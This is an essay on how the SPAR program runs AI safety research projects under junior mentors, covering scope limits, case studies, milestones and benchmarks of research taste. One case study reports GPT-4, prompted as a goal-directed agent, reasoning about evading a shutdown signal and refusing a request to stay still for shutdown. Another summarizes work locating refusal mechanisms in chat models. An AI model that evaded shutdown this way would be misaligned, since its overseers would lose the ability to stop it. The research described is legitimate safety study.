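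Wentworth thinks the hard problems in AI safety take roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, and that a doctorate in machine learning doesn't usually provide it. If Wentworth is right, many senior mentors lack that skill too, and replacing SPAR's PhD students with professors would not help much. Wentworth also assumed that the field mostly works on easy problems, and expected many researchers to disagree.

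The story of Alice and Bob is still a useful warning for SPAR, because Bob would have a good poster for Demo Day while Alice, who made the better decision, would have nothing to show. SPAR could offer a prize for the best-argued decision to abandon a project.

### Limits on what junior mentors can propose

The main safeguard is to limit the scope of projects. SPAR requires every project to fit within three months and have a theory of change, and junior graduate students and MATS scholars must also stay close to their existing research. Senior graduate students, postdocs, faculty and professionals at AI labs can propose anything within SPAR's focus areas, so a late-stage PhD student has as much freedom as a professor.

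Mentors who propose projects close to their own research probably know what others have tried and how long the work takes. Those projects may still be unimportant, though, if the mentor's thesis topic is minor. The theory of change should make this clear, but a skilled writer can connect almost any project to catastrophic risk, so SPAR's staff could also ask what anyone would do differently if the project succeeded.

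Three months of part-time work is very little time for a research project. Many MATS scholars who continued their research in 2024 felt that they had only begun to build momentum in the ten-week main program and were far from publishable results. Ten full-time weeks is about 400 hours, while a SPAR mentee works 65 to 260. A team has more hours in total but has to spend some of them coordinating.

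Some researchers think beginners should choose modest projects. One, commenting on *Picking Mentors For Research Programmes*, argued that undergraduates and new graduate students overvalue ambitious projects. In this commenter's view, a good easy project teaches skills that will be useful later, contributes at least a little to the field and is otherwise as easy as possible. The commenter's example was replicating a paper and analyzing more carefully what happens when the model's architecture changes.

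Another commenter replied that new PhD students at top computer science programs may already be too cautious. They often needed a paper to get in, so they have learned to look for straightforward projects. But the commenter agreed that many early MATS participants had been too ambitious.

Both can be right about different people. A replication suits a SPAR mentee who has never done research, and it also helps an inexperienced mentor because the team can check its result against the original. But the PhD student who proposes the replication may need to be bolder.

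Replications also have a drawback for mentees who want jobs, because they mainly teach mentees to run experiments quickly on an established research agenda. The organizations MATS interviewed mostly wanted people with that skill, but a majority of the technical ones expected people who create new agendas to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine work. A mentor could give mentees some practice at creating agendas by asking each of them to propose and defend the next project.

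### What became of three SPAR projects

Leon Lang's project in the 2023 pilot changed a great deal between proposal and write-up. Lang had developed the idea at MATS and described it in *Experiment idea RL agents evading learned shutdownability*. The plan was to use reinforcement learning to train an agent in a simple grid world. The agent would first learn that earplugs block an alarm. Then, without earplugs, it would learn to walk to a goal and stand still whenever the alarm sounded. Finally, Lang would give it both a goal and earplugs. If the agent put in the earplugs before setting off, it would have evaded a shutdown signal it had learned to obey.

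Lang acknowledged never having worked professionally on reinforcement learning, having only skimmed the paper on the proposed algorithm, and finding it very hard to judge whether the experiments were feasible. A reader who also had little machine learning experience thought a beginner could run the experiments.

The team tested language models instead. Lermen, van der Weij and Lang (2023) explained in *Exploring language model behaviours for shutdown avoidance* that this made the project much more feasible. Language models had already learned about the world from text, so the team could describe the alarm and the earplugs in a prompt. Lang's proposal had mentioned pretrained models as an alternative that would probably require large changes.

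GPT-4 reasoned correctly in 41 of 50 responses to the earplug scenarios. In one version, a person asked the agent to stay still so people could turn it off, and it refused all ten times. But the prompts told GPT-4 to act as a capable, goal-directed agent, and the team never trained it to shut down. The original proposal aimed to show a model evading shutdown behavior it had learned, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledged that they had not found a way to do this.

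This seems a reasonable compromise for a student project, since two mentees finished with public results and code, though on an easier question. SPAR's current limit on topics might not have prevented the problem, because the proposal came out of Lang's own work at MATS. Lang lacked experience with the method. SPAR could ask junior mentors whether they have used their proposed method before and, if not, who will help.

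Erik Jenner, another mentor in the pilot, offered a literature review on abstractions of computations, which are simpler descriptions of what a program or neural network does. The pilot's organizers later linked to *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, a post by Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) that compares three ways of testing an explanation of what a neural network computes. Each method accepts some explanations that at least one of the others rejects. Two of the methods check only the network's final output. Jenner and colleagues showed that an explanation can pass such a check even if it includes mechanisms the network doesn't have, as long as they don't affect the output.

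It isn't clear whether this post is the planned review. Jenner and colleagues thanked two SPAR participants, Dylan Xu and Joyee Chen, for conversations during their project, but neither is an author. The post shows that Jenner's contact with the project led to useful work, but it reveals much less about what the mentees produced. Even so, a literature review is a fairly safe choice for a junior mentor because it can be useful without a successful experiment.

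The Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students listed 11 projects from the pilot and linked to three public write-ups, though it called that list incomplete. Projects that went badly are less likely to have a write-up, so readers can't tell from the write-ups how often mentors chose poor directions.

A later SPAR project led to a more ambitious paper. Nina Rimsky (listed as Nina Panickssery in the paper) mentored Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso as they began studying why chat models refuse harmful requests. Their early write-up, *Refusal mechanisms*, covers one model, Llama-2-7b-chat. It reports that altering the activity of a small set of attention heads (components that move information between parts of a text) could make the model refuse harmless requests.

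The project continued at MATS under Neel Nanda, an established interpretability researcher. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) found that refusal in each of 13 open-source chat models depended on a single direction in the model's internal activity. SPAR deserves credit for starting this work, but the full paper also drew on MATS and a more senior mentor.

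Whether the paper is a success for junior mentoring can't be judged without knowing how experienced Panickssery was during the SPAR project. The paper lists Panickssery at Anthropic, but it appeared after the project, so Panickssery may not have worked there at the time.

### Steering a project through thirteen weeks

The table combines SPAR's existing requirements with some recommended steps.

| When | Step | Status |
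|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | Agree on the question and a stopping rule | SPAR requires the question in the proposal; the stopping rule is a recommendation |
| By week 3 | Get an early result | Recommendation |
| Week 6 or 7 | Ask an outside senior researcher to review the project | SPAR required a midterm report in 2025; the outside review is a recommendation |
| Within a week of the review | Continue, narrow, change or stop | The mentor already decides this; the deadline is a recommendation |

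A stopping rule specifies a result and a deadline for reaching it. For Lang's original plan, the rule could have been, "If the agent doesn't reliably stop for the alarm in the smallest grid by the end of week 3, we switch to language models." Writing this down in week 1 makes it easier for a mentee to bring up switching later, since the mentor has already agreed to the rule.

A little evidence for planning this way comes from AI models. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose experiments. In one variant, they made a model think for longer between experiments, and it often predicted results in numbers and listed criteria for abandoning an experiment. This variant was 1.38 times as efficient with computing power, but the 95% confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no improvement. The model also searched the literature more widely, so the stopping criteria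 may not have been what helped.

A team can check whether its question is clear by explaining it to an outsider. One commenter on *Picking Mentors For Research Programmes* suggested that any other MATS participant or mentor should be able to understand a project, including its motivation and success criteria, in about three minutes. Another objected that this would be bad advice in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, where many good projects need more background. Those teams could instead explain their project to someone in the same subfield.

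The early result can be crude, but it should test the part of the plan most likely to fail. In TasteVal, the strongest human experts used their first experiment to measure how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. A SPAR team can do the same by running its baseline several times before trying anything new. A policy team could write a two-page answer from its first few sources and see what is missing.

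The midpoint reviewer should have no stake in the project and should have supervised similar work. Reviewing every project for an hour would have taken 137 hours in Spring 2026. Reviewing only the quarter of projects with the least experienced mentors would have taken about 34.

MATS has used a similar check between its main program and its four-month extension. In 2024, scholars who wanted to continue needed their mentor's endorsement, independent funding and a good research plan. MATS had alumni and other contractors judge the plans, and accepted 72% of the 50 applicants. SPAR could also have alumni review plans if it can't find enough senior reviewers, though alumni might share a junior mentor's blind spots.

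After a review in week 7, each mentee has only 30 to 120 working hours left. Narrowing the question is usually the safest choice, because the team can keep its code and data. Switching to a new question makes sense if the team can reuse most of its code and data. If the project has to stop, the mentees should write up what they tried and why it failed, and staff should help any who want to join another team.

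Someone also has to notice when a team ignores its own plan. The pilot was weak at this, and its organizers wanted to follow later projects more closely and help correct their course. A research manager can do some of this without being an expert in every subject, for example by asking in week 4 whether the team got its early result and what it decided.

MATS found that research managers were more helpful in the 2024 extension than in its main program, largely because mentors were less involved and scholars more independent. Scholars valued help choosing and prioritizing directions, and being accountable to someone. SPAR teams whose mentor has only two hours a week may benefit from research managers for the same reasons. However, MATS based its findings on interviews and on surveys with only 16 and 18 responses from a group of 36, and it had no comparison group.

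Some scholars didn't know how to use their research manager, especially those with little experience with managers. The feedback also included requests for more proactive contact so that nobody would "fall through the cracks". Kairos's planned research managers should therefore schedule the first meetings themselves and set milestones with the team.

### Whether experts agree on good directions

An outside review is only useful if experienced researchers can tell good directions from bad ones. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested how often they agree. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals that an AI model had written, with four researchers assessing each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often each researcher preferred the same proposal as researchers from the other pair, where guessing would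 give about 50%:

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 53% | 49% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |

The researchers at first agreed 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. Discussion alone didn't help. Agreement rose to 68% only for comparisons that had been discussed and also met the standard for strong confidence, and fewer than a fifth of the comparisons after discussion met that standard.

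These figures may be too pessimistic for SPAR. The same AI system wrote all the proposals, so they may have varied less in quality than real ones. The researchers also had only six months to four years of experience in AI safety, like many junior mentors, and more senior people might agree more often. But agreement doesn't make a judgment correct, and nobody carried out the projects to see which turned out better.

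Baig and colleagues had an AI model classify the causes of 129 disagreements. About a third came from misreading, confusing text or not knowing about earlier work, which a conversation can fix. Another 44% came from different expectations about how AI systems behave or from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. A midpoint reviewer should therefore look for missing literature, unclear claims and experiments that can't answer the question. If the reviewer's only objection is that the topic is unimportant, the mentor should get a second opinion before dropping it.

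AI models are not yet a good substitute for that second opinion. Baig and colleagues tested them on 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher had a clear and confident preference. They estimated that experienced researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and the others did about as well as chance. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers could discuss their judgments while the models couldn't. The reply accepted this but argued that giving models more time to reason was the fairer comparison.

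Reviewers can also fail to notice that AI wrote a proposal. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues secretly entered two AI-written proposals in the first selection round for Anthropic's fellowship. None of the selectors noticed. One proposal came last and the other came 37th out of 74.

Models do much better once someone has chosen the problem. *TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025) distinguishes strategic taste (choosing problems) from tactical taste (designing experiments and interpreting results). TasteVal measures only the tactical kind. Models and 24 human experts worked on eight AI research tasks, and a separate coding agent ran the experiments they proposed. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best expert on each task. A model's run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

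SPAR projects are usually messier than these tasks, which had a clear score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, although the drop was not statistically significant. Models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for chance variation and rarely gave up on an idea midway.

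Research in other fields also suggests that choosing questions is harder for AI than designing studies. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions. By contrast, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compared AI-written proposals with papers that researchers later published and found that the models matched researchers' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Unlike the models in TasteVal, these models worked from the literature and couldn't improve their proposals by running experiments.

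A junior mentor can use an AI model to suggest experiments, predict their results and look for simpler explanations. The mentor still has to insist on repeated runs and decide when to stop, and should ask an experienced researcher about the choice of question. Mentees need to understand the plan too. Organizations told MATS that junior engineers often accept AI-written code uncritically, and a beginner could easily accept a model's proposed experiment the same way. Before the team runs an experiment, the mentor can ask the mentee to explain, without the model's help, which result would prove the idea wrong.
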